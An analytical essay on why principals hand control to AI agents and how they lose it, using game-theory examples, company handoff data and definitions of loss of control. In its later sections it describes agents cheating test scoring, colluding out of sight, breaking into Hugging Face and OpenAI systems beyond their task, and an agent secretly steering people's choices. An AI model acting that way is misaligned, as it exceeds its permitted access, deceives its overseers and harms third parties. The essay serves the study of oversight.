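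Agents built on language models have so far been much less independent than their publicity suggests. Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posted on the social network X, became famous in 2024 after the investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin. Cryptocurrency holdings associated with it were later worth millions of dollars, but its creator, Andy Ayrey, controlled the wallets. In October 2024, the AI company Nous Research and the blockchain company Flashbots gave another chatbot sole possession of the passwords to its accounts. Its makers could no longer post in its name, but X could have suspended its account, and whoever ran its computer could have switched it off.

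Taking control away from an owner can also hand it to somebody else. In November 2024, a game called Freysa gave an agent a pool of money and public instructions never to release it. People paid to send the agent messages, and the sender of the 482nd persuaded it to hand over about $47,000, even though its makers had done nothing to undo their public commitment. In March 2025, an intruder reached the control panel of AIXBT, an agent that commented on cryptocurrency, and had it send away about $106,000. The panel gave the intruder a way in, but it also let AIXBT's maintainers shut off access afterwards. In 2026, the agent MJ Rathbun seemed unstoppable to the people it dealt with until its operator deleted its machine.

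### What the option to recall is worth

Most principals have a reason not to make an agent irrevocable, because they may have given it the wrong goal. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that such mistakes are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". In their example, OpenAI rewarded a program for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle around the targets that earned points and never finished the race. Like the parties to a contract, designers can't foresee every situation and often plan to revise the terms as they learn more, which a principal can't do after giving up the power to recall the agent.

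In the two-firm example, Anna gains 50 if she alone commits to the false cost of 25. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the instructions are badly wrong and she loses 600 that she could have saved by stopping the agent. Her average loss is then 60, which is more than the gain, so she should keep the power to stop it. She should give up that power only if the chance of such a mistake is below about 8%. Even then, a one-season commitment may bring most of the gain with much less risk.

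This objection is weaker if the agent has a narrow task that ends soon, such as making one bid, since little can go wrong in that time. It also fails if principals expect someone else to force them to recall the agent. Some shops use safes with a time delay, so that a robber can't make the clerk open them at once. For the same reason, a publisher who expects a government to demand a document's removal may prefer to be unable to remove it. The option to recall an agent is also worth little to a principal who is about to die and has nobody trustworthy to leave that option to.

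The objection also assumes that the principal bears the full loss from the agent's mistakes. Suppose 540 of the 600 falls on other people. Anna's own average loss is then only 6, and she gains by making the agent irrevocable, while the others together bear an average loss of 54 and cannot stop it.

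## Whether competition forces principals to delegate

In the examples so far, Anna and Ben delegate because they benefit from it. Some people make the stronger claim that competition leaves principals no real choice. An opinion piece on NDTV Profit warns that in competitive markets "a firm that refuses to automate may lose to one that does". If so, people could give up control over important decisions even though they would all rather keep it.

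The argument that competition forces principals to delegate assumes that an agent acting with less supervision gives its principal an advantage, that at least some rivals will take that advantage, that falling behind them is worse than the added risk of leaving an agent unsupervised, and that no agreement or law restrains everyone. Any of these four premises can fail while the others hold, and the consequences depend on which one fails.

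### Three versions of the race

Suppose Anna and Ben each run an AI company and can supervise their agents closely or loosely. If both choose the same, they share the market and each earns 50. If only one is loose, that firm works faster and takes 20 from the other. Loose supervision also costs a firm 10 on average, because the firm has to pay for some of the damage its agents do.

With these numbers, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, like the market in which both principals gave their agents a false cost. Changing one number makes it a different game.

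| What a firm earns if | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| both supervise closely | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| it alone is loose | 60 | 45 | 60 |
| it alone supervises closely | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| both are loose | 40 | 40 | 20 |

In the stag hunt, buyers make a careless firm cut its prices, which costs it 15, but only when they could buy from a careful rival instead. Neither firm then wants to be loose alone. But if Anna expects Ben to loosen, she should too, because she would get 40 rather than 30. The game has one equilibrium where both firms are careful and another where both are loose. In a third, each firm loosens one time in three, but the slightest change in what they expect of each other would push them towards one of the other two. The game is named after a story about hunters who can catch a hare alone but need each other to catch a stag.

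In the game of chicken, accidents are much worse when both firms supervise their agents loosely, and each firm loses 30 instead of 10. A firm whose rival supervises loosely now does better by staying careful. In two equilibria, one firm supervises loosely and the other carefully. In a third, each firm supervises loosely half the time, so both do so in a quarter of cases.

Competition therefore forces both firms to loosen only in the prisoner's dilemma, where a promise to be careful is worthless unless the penalty for breaking it is more than 10. In the stag hunt, each firm loosens because it fears the other will, and good evidence that the other is being careful would stop it. In chicken, the third premise fails because falling behind is better than sharing the risk. Each firm still wants to be the only one to loosen, and it can gain by making that choice hard to reverse.

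All this depends on who bears the losses from accidents. If outsiders bore 20 of the 30 lost in the chicken game, each firm would count only 10, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma again.

### Why the pressure grows

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours. Agents can do 90 of them, and people spend the other 10 reviewing and deciding. If the agents work thirty times faster, their part takes 3 hours and the project takes 13. The human steps now take up 77% of the total instead of 10%. However fast the agents become, the project can't take less than 10 hours.

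Before the speed-up, a firm that dropped the human steps would have finished about 11 projects in 1,000 hours instead of 10. Afterwards, it would finish 333 instead of 77. In the ten hours it spends on review, the firm could once have completed a ninth of a project, and now it could complete more than three projects. A firm that follows the review rule may therefore stop reviewing even though its agents are no more reliable than before.

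In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning, known in computing as Amdahl's law, to the companies that build the most advanced AI. They work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. As evidence, they cite Anthropic's statement that sessions with its Claude models spend around 80% of the time waiting for a person. This figure is close to the 77% above but measures something different, because a session that someone leaves open over lunch counts as waiting even if that person has three other agents at work.

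The calculation also assumes that all work stops while people do their part. But a firm can let agents start the next project while people check the last one, or hire more reviewers. This works less well when the next step depends on the reviewers' decision. And if experiments are already waiting for computer chips, dropping the human steps saves little time. The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) lists computing power as another limit on progress.

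Falling behind may also become more damaging. Anthropic expects, in a document quoted by Pistillo and colleagues, that once models help build their successors, an early advantage could grow "into a durable lead in AI itself". A company that believes this will accept more risk to avoid coming second.

### Execution, review and decisions at AI companies

Pistillo and colleagues use "Handoff" for the process in which AI companies pass their own research and development to agents until no person directs, carries out, reviews or authorises it. They distinguish between handing over execution, review and decisions. The companies reported the figures below, except for the review rates, which Pistillo and colleagues calculated from company reports.

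| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Execution** | Claude wrote over 90% of the code added to the company's codebase (November 2026) | Agents worked 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day (October 2026) |
| **Review** | Safety reviewers read about 50 of an estimated 50 to 100 million transcripts a week | 0.001% to 0.01% of coding agents' sessions went to a person for safety review |
| **Decisions** | Claude "leads" 26% of research and development work (August 2026), up from under 1% in February | People set research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system |

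OpenAI's success rates suggest that companies are not close to handing over execution completely, although Pistillo and colleagues conclude that they are. According to the November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, agents working alone completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. The amount of code an agent writes also doesn't show how much of it a person had to specify or correct.

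The review figures count only safety reviews. At Anthropic, other AI systems read the transcripts and flag one or two in every thousand, about 100,000 a week, and people read about 50 of those. The figures show that safety teams depend almost entirely on automated monitors. They leave out other checks on the agents' work, such as a researcher reading an agent's answer and sending it back.

Pistillo and colleagues propose a better measure, planting flaws in the agents' work and counting how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. They found no published test of this kind for the reviewers. Noticing a problem may not be enough. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began looking three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

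Of all their work, companies have delegated decisions the least. The body of the Apollo report accepts that people still make the consequential decisions to go ahead or stop. Its summary, however, takes the 26% figure to mean that agents increasingly make high-level decisions, such as safety assessments and whether to deploy a model. The figure doesn't show this, because Claude counts as "leading" a task if it does most of the work from a general request while people supervise, correct and approve.

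There are early signs of change. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 18 November, some researchers had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent.

People can also keep the formal right to decide while agents gain the real authority. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their agent was secretly promoting. They don't say how often people would have chosen it anyway, so the size of the agent's influence is unclear.

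They expect the handover to be complete soon and say the companies themselves give a date of 2027 or 2028. But OpenAI's stated goal for March 2028 is an automated researcher that works under human supervision, which would not meet their definition of a complete handover.

### How much faster research has become

If agents give a large advantage, companies that use them heavily should be improving their models faster. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its findings on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

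The effect looks smaller at OpenAI. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's version of an index of model capabilities. Epoch AI, the research organisation that created the index, puts the general trend since late 2024 at 14 points a year. OpenAI's figure is only 17% higher, although its researchers' use of agents grew elevenfold in a few months. OpenAI's and Anthropic's results aren't directly comparable, because they use different indices and periods, and Anthropic's data include unreleased models.

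In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported a much larger gain, estimating that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026), METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company equally fast. Even if the polls were right, the bottleneck calculation could reconcile them with METR's result. If AI speeds up 55% of the work twelvefold and the rest stays the same, the whole process goes only about twice as fast.

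Researchers disagree about how strong such bottlenecks are. A commenter on a post by Thomas Kwa of METR points out that if a researcher spends half their time on things other than coding, faster coding can at most double their output. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that making staff five times as fast would be enough to double overall progress, and disputes an Anthropic estimate that implies a far larger speedup would be needed.

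METR's result gives only limited support to the first premise. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they used AI mainly as an assistant, so most of the advantage came while people were still directing the work. Similarly, OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. This answer shows how much they value having agents, but not how much they would gain by supervising them less.

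These reports don't show that competition is the cause, either. OpenAI writes that it wants automated research because it could make AI cheaper and help solve safety problems. A company with no rivals could have the same reasons. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to compare similar firms under strong and weak competition and measure how closely they supervise their agents.

### What the 2026 pauses show

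Competition has not stopped OpenAI from pausing or restricting its own work, which suggests that AI companies still have some choice. In July 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training and restored it with more restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August, early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities led OpenAI to confine work on that model to more secure systems.

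This refutes the claim that companies will loosen supervision whatever happens, but it doesn't refute the prisoner's dilemma, because the payoffs can change. In the example above, loose supervision costs a firm 10 on average. If an incident convinces the firm that the cost is above 20, close supervision becomes its best choice whatever its rival does. Once better safeguards bring the expected cost back down, the firm is tempted to loosen supervision again.

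OpenAI's data also show that the sacrifice was limited. The July measures sharply reduced the computing power used for reinforcement learning. After the August restrictions, however, OpenAI's researchers found other uses for the chips. In the following week, computing for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but computing for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the loss. These figures imply that total computing for the workloads OpenAI analysed fell by only about 2%.

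The pause also did not reverse the trend towards delegation. In mid-August, agents at OpenAI worked 3.1 days for every day of human labour. By October they worked 5.7 days per researcher per day, and in November the company released its next Astra model. The response did include more human work on safety, and OpenAI's documented effort in that area was 77% higher in September than in January.

A pause would be stronger evidence against the argument if a company gave up a lead for many months, without having had an incident of its own, while its rivals carried on. Two weeks is too short to show what a company would lose by doing that.

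Many people in the industry would prefer to slow down together. Pistillo and colleagues cite *Pacing the Frontier*, a July statement signed by 1,386 employees of AI companies. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump opposed it. Yet in the same months, Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, according to METR's data.

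People who want everyone to slow down, but don't slow down alone, could be in either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Once their rivals had joined an agreement to slow down, they would keep it in a stag hunt but not in a prisoner's dilemma. Publicly supporting a slowdown is easy in both cases, so it doesn't show which one they are in.

Secrecy makes an agreement harder to reach. Anthropic removed much of the evidence from METR's published report. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing partly that the details might help others go faster. That concern is reasonable, but rivals can't confirm that a company has slowed down if they can't see how it works.

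### Military decision speed

Armed forces have the clearest reason to give up case-by-case approval. A missile flying low over the sea at 300 metres a second may come into view about 27 kilometres from a ship, which leaves the crew 90 seconds to respond. If several arrive at once, people can't approve each shot in time.

American policy allows some delegation to autonomous weapons. The 2023 version of the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires these weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve every shot. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before the department develops or fields them. Supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from this review, as long as they don't target people. The Deputy Secretary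 of Defense can also waive most of the review when there is an urgent military need, which is when competitive pressure is likely to be greatest.

Automatic missile defence is relatively safe for both sides, because it mostly destroys incoming weapons. Automating the decision to strike back at a country is more like a game of chicken. Each side may want to react faster than the other, but if both automate, a false alarm could start a war before anyone can correct it. Governments have some reason to avoid this even without a treaty. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, though neither country can inspect the other's systems to check.

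### How a population stops checking

Most people who use AI agents aren't racing to build the next model or win a war, but they may still influence one another. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, models users who choose among five strategies:

- They accept a conclusion only after working through the reasons themselves.
- They develop the result with the AI over several rounds.
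- They let the AI do the work and audit it before use.
- They check only the tasks on which an error would be costly.
- They accept whatever the AI produces unless an error is obvious.

Users change strategy depending on how much they trust the system, how many errors they notice and how much effort checking takes. Those who begin with high trust and want to produce a lot may keep checking rarely, because they then notice few errors and see no reason to check more.

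Hila describes the choice between careful and careless use of AI as a prisoner's dilemma for society. Small groups face a situation closer to a stag hunt, in which members can agree to disclose their use of AI and keep track of sources. Hila proposes three possible equilibria: nearly everyone stops checking, a stubborn minority keeps checking, or institutions set and enforce standards.

The first of these is "delegation lock-in". In Hila's formula, a person who adopts a way of working that *n* people use gets *P*(*n*)/*C* + *rn*, where *P* is the quality of the results, *C* is the effort, and *r* is the benefit from each person who works the same way. With unchecked use of AI, quality eventually falls as *n* grows, because errors spread and people lose the ability to recognise them.

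To see how this could trap people, suppose there are 100 users. Unchecked work is worth 80, minus 0.4 for each person who skips the checks. Checked work is worth 45, because it takes more effort. Either way, a user gains another 0.3 for each person who works the same way. If everyone checks, each gets 45 + 30 = 75. If nobody does, each gets 80 − 40 + 30 = 70. But a user always does better by skipping the checks, by about 5 when everyone else checks and about 25 when nobody else does. As more people skip the checks, everyone becomes worse off, and anyone who goes back to checking alone loses more.

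A small increase in the value of checked work can change this. If it were worth 55 instead of 45, checking would be the better choice as long as fewer than 25 people skipped it. Above that number, skipping would be better and would spread to everyone. A busy month could push the group past the threshold, and the group would not go back to checking by itself afterward.

Hila's paper is conceptual, has no data, and proposes the three equilibria without deriving them from the equations. Lock-in may also end once there are too many errors to ignore. Widespread delegation isn't always a trap. Han and colleagues describe an evolutionary model, based on the group game with a shared risk, in which choosing a ready-made agent was the most beneficial option in the long run.

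### Buyers, insurers and laws

Competition can also reward careful supervision. A hospital or bank may pay more for a reliable system than for one finished a month earlier, and many firms still deploy simple agents under human supervision. In the first game, both firms would supervise closely if buyers made any firm that supervised loosely lose more than 10. If buyers could punish loose supervision only when the other firm supervised closely, the game would become the stag hunt.

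Buyers can judge a finished product more easily than the process behind it. A customer may notice that a model gives wrong answers but can't see whether a person or an agent approved the developer's testing method. Buyers also have little reason to pay for preventing harm to strangers.

Insurers could look more closely, because they pay for some of that harm. Their influence depends on the contract. A firm that pays the same premium however it supervises its agents has less reason to be careful than an uninsured one. If the premium falls when the firm proves that it supervises well, the saving offsets the cost of careful work. An insurer can also refuse the risk. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, has offered optional general liability clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI. Firms without cover must bear such losses themselves, which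 gives them a reason to be careful as long as they could pay.

A law can bind every rival at once. Airlines compete on cost, but none of the large American passenger airlines can save money by flying with one pilot, because federal rules require at least two. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a fine of more than 10 for loose supervision would raise both firms' earnings from 40 to 50. So even firms that care only about profit should want such a rule, provided it applies to their rivals. OpenAI has asked for a modest rule of this kind, which would require it and other companies to publicly track their progress towards AI that improves itself.

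The law doesn't yet do this for AI research. Pistillo and colleagues find that current and proposed rules mostly don't require companies to disclose how much of their research they have handed to agents. Two bills introduced in Congress in July 2026, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, would give the government emergency powers over dangerous systems rather than set a common standard of supervision. Pistillo and colleagues would start by having companies disclose which decisions they reserve for people, such as starting a large training run or deploying a model, and how often their staff reject flawed proposals planted as a test.

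A law could make a list of decisions reserved for humans binding, but this would remove the competitive pressure to delegate only among the companies the law covers. An American company could still fear a foreign rival that lets agents decide, and that fear would be harder to relieve than fear of a domestic competitor subject to the same inspectors.

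## What counts as losing control, and how it happens to a single principal

Principals may leave an agent unwatched to save time, distance themselves from what it does or keep up with a rival. If they later want to change its goal or stop it and can't, they have lost control of it. But researchers disagree about how harmful and how lasting the failure must be to count, so the same event can be a loss of control under one definition and a minor fault under another.

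### Definitions and degrees

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review written for governments, distinguishes passive from active loss of control. In a passive loss, people delegate important decisions to systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight. In an active loss, the system behaves in ways that undermine human control. The next edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), defines loss of control more strictly. As quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), it requires that systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible.

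*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Apollo Research, 2025) grades events by how bad and how permanent they are. A deviation is undesirable but doesn't count as a loss of control. A bounded loss can do great damage, but people can still contain it, perhaps with great effort. A strict loss is permanent and affects every nation.

The broadest definition of losing control comes from *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly. It covers any situation in which "humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system", even if the loss of control is temporary and harmless and the agent does not resist.

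The table applies the last three tests to four cases.

| Case | Regaining control is extremely costly or impossible | Deviation, bounded loss or strict loss | People cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent disobeys, but its operators contain it within an hour | No | Deviation, unless it did great damage in that hour | Depends on whether they could do it again |
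| Nobody dares to switch an agent off because the business depends on it | Perhaps, if stopping it would be ruinous | Nothing to grade until it does harm | Unclear, because people can stop it but won't |
| An agent faithfully pursues a goal that its principal has dropped and cannot recall | Yes | Depends on the damage | Yes |
| An agent's owner controls it, but its victims do not | No | No | No |

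In the first case, the operators may have had good control or may just have been lucky, since they might have needed a day if the agent had disobeyed on a Sunday. Even an hour may be too long for some tasks. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece about military systems, proposes that the people responsible must be able to prevent, interrupt or contain unauthorised actions within the time the task allows. An hour is fast enough for an agent that drafts emails, but not for one that can empty a bank account in a minute.

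The second case is a passive loss if nobody really oversees the agent any more. Apollo's grades don't cover it until something goes wrong, though its *Playbook* acknowledges that people could be heading for a bounded or strict loss before any damage appears.

In the third case, the agent might be paying for a public weather station that its principal no longer wants to fund. The agent harms nobody except the principal and does exactly what the principal once asked. Neither active nor passive loss describes this well, because the agent isn't undermining anyone and the principal may be watching it closely. One definition surveyed in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) would cover this case because it treats the loss itself as a harm.

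The fourth case resembles that of MJ Rathbun, whose operator could have stopped it at any moment, although Shambaugh could not. Calling this a loss of control would draw attention away from the one person who had control. Salvaggio (2026) makes a similar complaint in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*. He thinks an earlier report by the UN panel defines AI in a way that avoids mentioning the people behind it.

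The UN definition is the most useful one for a single principal if it also specifies who must have control and how quickly they must be able to use it. Loss of control is separate from the amount of damage, because an agent can do great harm while its owner has full control of it, or no harm after its owner can no longer recall it.

### A goal that leaves something out

An instruction usually covers only some of what a principal cares about. The omission becomes dangerous if the agent pursues the goal single-mindedly, if what the goal includes competes with what it leaves out, and if the principal doesn't correct the goal in time. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) proves that under conditions like these, an agent can keep improving by its own measure while the principal becomes worse and worse off.

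Suppose Anna's agent divides 100 hours a week between finding new customers and looking after existing ones. If it spends *x* hours on new customers and *y* on existing ones, the week is worth √*x* + √*y* to Anna, but she told the agent only to find new customers. It begins with 20 hours on new customers and 80 on existing ones, which is worth about 13.4. As it shifts hours to new customers, the value rises to about 14.1 at an even split, then falls to 10 when existing customers get no time. If Anna checks early on, she sees an improvement and has no reason to doubt the goal she set.

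In this example, Anna loses less than a third of what she could have had. If the week were worth *x* times *y* instead, because new customers are useless unless they stay, its value would rise from 1,600 to 2,500 and then fall to zero. The harm therefore depends on how much a gain in one thing can make up for having none of another.

Language models usually know a lot about what people want without being told, and Anna can usually rewrite the goal as soon as customers complain, so most incomplete goals are a nuisance that the principal can correct. They lead to a loss of control only if the principal can't correct them, for example because the agent works too fast or the principal has made it irrevocable. An agent that knows what people want may also not respect it. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, agents took part in an attack that they described in their recorded reasoning as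 outside their task.

### Resources as a means to almost any goal

Steve Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that agents with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as money, computing power and their own continued operation, even if they didn't value these for their own sake. An agent that wants to cure a disease and one that wants to win at poker can both do more with a larger budget, and neither can do anything after being switched off.

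A small example shows why this could hold for agents whose goals nobody knows. An agent must choose between a door that leads to one outcome and a door that leads to a choice of three. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, it will prefer the second door three times out of four. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more generally that, in environments with certain symmetries, the best plan for most possible goals keeps more options open, and being switched off usually removes nearly all of them.

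The argument depends on three further premises: the agent plans far enough ahead to benefit from extra resources, the benefit outweighs what it gives up to get them, and nothing in its goal or training counts against taking them. Each can be false. An agent that has to book a hotel room for tonight gains nothing from acquiring a data centre. Developers also select for agents that do what users ask, so the goals of trained agents are not a random sample of all possible goals. Turner has since warned against applying his theorem directly to trained systems.

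So the argument applies best to open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible, and to goals so difficult that the agent's own resources aren't enough. The Hugging Face agents sought access to other people's systems because they were stuck on a test. That is evidence that an agent may take resources nobody gave it when it can't otherwise finish a task, but not that agents stockpile resources in case they need them later.

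### Passing the work on

Work can continue after a principal stops an agent. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, distinguishes between revoking an agent's mandate, which ends its authority to act for the principal, and shutting it down, which ends its operation. A customer may have the power to revoke the mandate, while the company that runs the agent has the power to shut it down. If the agent has started sub-agents, both powers must cover them too.

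Eurasia Review describes a hypothetical operator who finds that a military logistics system is using unreliable data and suspends its authority to redirect shipments. The main screen confirms the order and the operator believes the system has stopped, but a sub-agent keeps issuing changes through another service.

Suppose a stop order has a 99% chance of reaching each sub-agent, independently of the others. Ten sub-agents will all stop about 90% of the time, but a hundred will all stop only about 37% of the time.

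This assumes that the order has to reach each sub-agent separately. If all of them need the same password or run on the same server, the principal can stop them together by revoking the password or shutting down the server. The risk is therefore much greater if sub-agents can open their own accounts, run on machines the principal doesn't know about, or hire agents that belong to someone else.

Pistillo and colleagues fear that handing AI research to agents could start a "misalignment cycle", in which faults pass from one model to the next. A misaligned agent could influence the training of its successor or sabotage the tests meant to reveal a fault, and the successor could then do the same with greater ability. This remains a prediction, since the misaligned behaviour they cite from 2026 consists of attempts to hack websites and companies, not to pass faults to a new model.

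### Dependence

A principal can also lose control of an agent that works well. The agent takes over a task, the people who used to do it leave or forget how, and stopping the agent becomes harder than putting up with its faults. Reviewers who have grown used to good results may miss those faults. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) lists such over-trust among about 30 general ways control can fail.

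Suppose a firm believes there is a 5% chance that its agent is doing damage that will cost 1,000, which is an expected loss of 50. If employees can take over for a day, stopping the agent to investigate costs only 20, so the firm stops it. Once those employees have left, stopping the agent costs 200, and the firm lets it run unless the chance of damage seems higher than 20%. The agent's behaviour is the same in both cases, but a 5% chance of damage is no longer enough for the firm to stop it.

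A firm that depends on an AI agent is like a business whose manager has run it for so long that nobody else understands it. Firms also depend on electricity, but nobody calls that a loss of control, because an electricity supply doesn't make decisions for the firm. Boards do dismiss such managers, though the business may suffer badly as a result. Dependence therefore usually makes it harder for a single firm to take back control, but not impossible. It is most dangerous when something else has gone wrong, because it makes the firm reluctant to shut the agent down.

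### Whether economics predicts modest losses

Economists, who have studied unreliable agents for decades, disagree with some AI researchers about how much a principal is likely to lose. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued in *What failure looks like* (2019) that AI systems would pursue easily measured substitutes for what people want, and that people would gradually become unable to correct them. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) that economic models of agency give no reason to expect such extreme losses. In those models, the principal typically loses an "agency rent", the amount they pay an agent beyond the cost of its work because they can't observe the work directly.

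For example, suppose an employee can work on a project or slack off, and will work only if doing so raises their average pay by at least 10. The project is worth 100 to the firm if it succeeds, which happens 80% of the time if the employee works and 40% otherwise. The firm can see only whether the project succeeds, so it offers a bonus for success. A bonus of 25 is just enough, because working raises the employee's average bonus from 10 to 20. The firm keeps 60 on average. If it could watch the employee, it could pay 10 for the effort and keep 70, so the rent is 10.

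Now suppose a more capable employee succeeds 90% of the time when working and 40% when slacking off. A bonus of 20 is then enough, the average payment is 18, and the rent falls to 8. In this example, the firm loses less to the more capable agent, as Hanson's argument would allow.

Carlier and Davidson (2020) found in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* that the principal-agent literature gives little support to either side. Its models rarely include an agent much more capable than its principal. They usually assume that someone can enforce the contract and that the agent works because it wants to be paid.

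The example makes these assumptions too, since the employee can only work or slack off. Suppose they could also empty the firm's bank account, which holds 5,000, and disappear. A bonus of 25 would not prevent this. Firms normally rely on banks, the police and the employee's fear of prison to stop this kind of theft, and a model of bonuses can leave these out because they are already in place.

Whether an AI agent can cause a catastrophe therefore depends on what it can reach and whether anyone can stop it or undo the damage. Greater intelligence may help it reach more, but these models don't include that effect, so they are a better guide when the principal limits the agent's resources. If the account holds only 50, the firm can't lose more than 50 from it, however clever or badly motivated the agent is.

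### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. According to OpenAI's technical report, it tested GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model used only within the company. The tests took place in sandboxes, environments closed off from the internet and the company's other systems. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

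*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by researchers at METR and Redwood Research, examines a case in which OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that were each supposed to work alone. Errors in the test made some of their tasks impossible. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

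Most agents in the test took no part in the attack. But Wijk and colleagues found that of the 533 agents active in the group while it was growing, more than 90% quickly joined. They also found that some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others.

The agents broke into another company's systems mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could get a passing score on impossible tasks. They had already found a way to cheat, but expected an additional check to catch them. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never implemented that check.

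They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and also compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, said OpenAI had lost control of "a big chunk" of its computing infrastructure. The outside investigation didn't cover the compromise at OpenAI.

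OpenAI didn't stop the attack and didn't know about it at the time, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face's systems were compromised from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July. By then the attack had faded, partly because it had revealed little about the scoring and partly because many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. The investigators don't know why so many ended together.

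OpenAI had earlier warnings. Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* reports that people at OpenAI noticed agents communicating in May and blocked the access they were using. But the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't know about the agents' message board or understand why it mattered. OpenAI could have switched off every agent in the test, but it lacked the information that would have led it to do so.

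This was a loss of control under the UN definition, because for several days OpenAI could not reliably limit what its agents did. Pistillo and colleagues class this year's incidents as bounded losses. The incident would not meet the 2026 Safety Report's definition, because OpenAI regained control without extreme cost.

It also combined several of the routes described above. The principal had specified the agents' goal badly, and the agents sought access as a means to achieve it. They also passed work to other agents. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that traced back to it.

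Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* argues that the agents in the incident took obedience too far rather than rebelled, because they never had goals of their own and were trying to complete a task that people had set. On this view, responsibility stays with whoever defines the goals. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* presents the incident as a warning about capable agents that pursue goals that conflict with human intentions.

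Either description is compatible with a loss of control, which doesn't require an agent to have invented its own goal. The difference between them matters more for choosing a remedy. Better instructions might be enough if the agents only served an assigned goal too eagerly. But that doesn't explain well why some agents were willing to sacrifice their own tasks, and OpenAI itself lists agents adopting goals from one another among the causes.

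The evidence is limited because Wijk and colleagues spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI also chose the period they could investigate and could remove non-public information, though the researchers say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions without an explicit note.

The test conditions also make it hard to predict what the same models would do for ordinary customers. OpenAI claims that the safeguards in its public products would have identified the behaviour as unsafe. The outside investigators did not check the claims in OpenAI's report.

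### Other incidents in 2026

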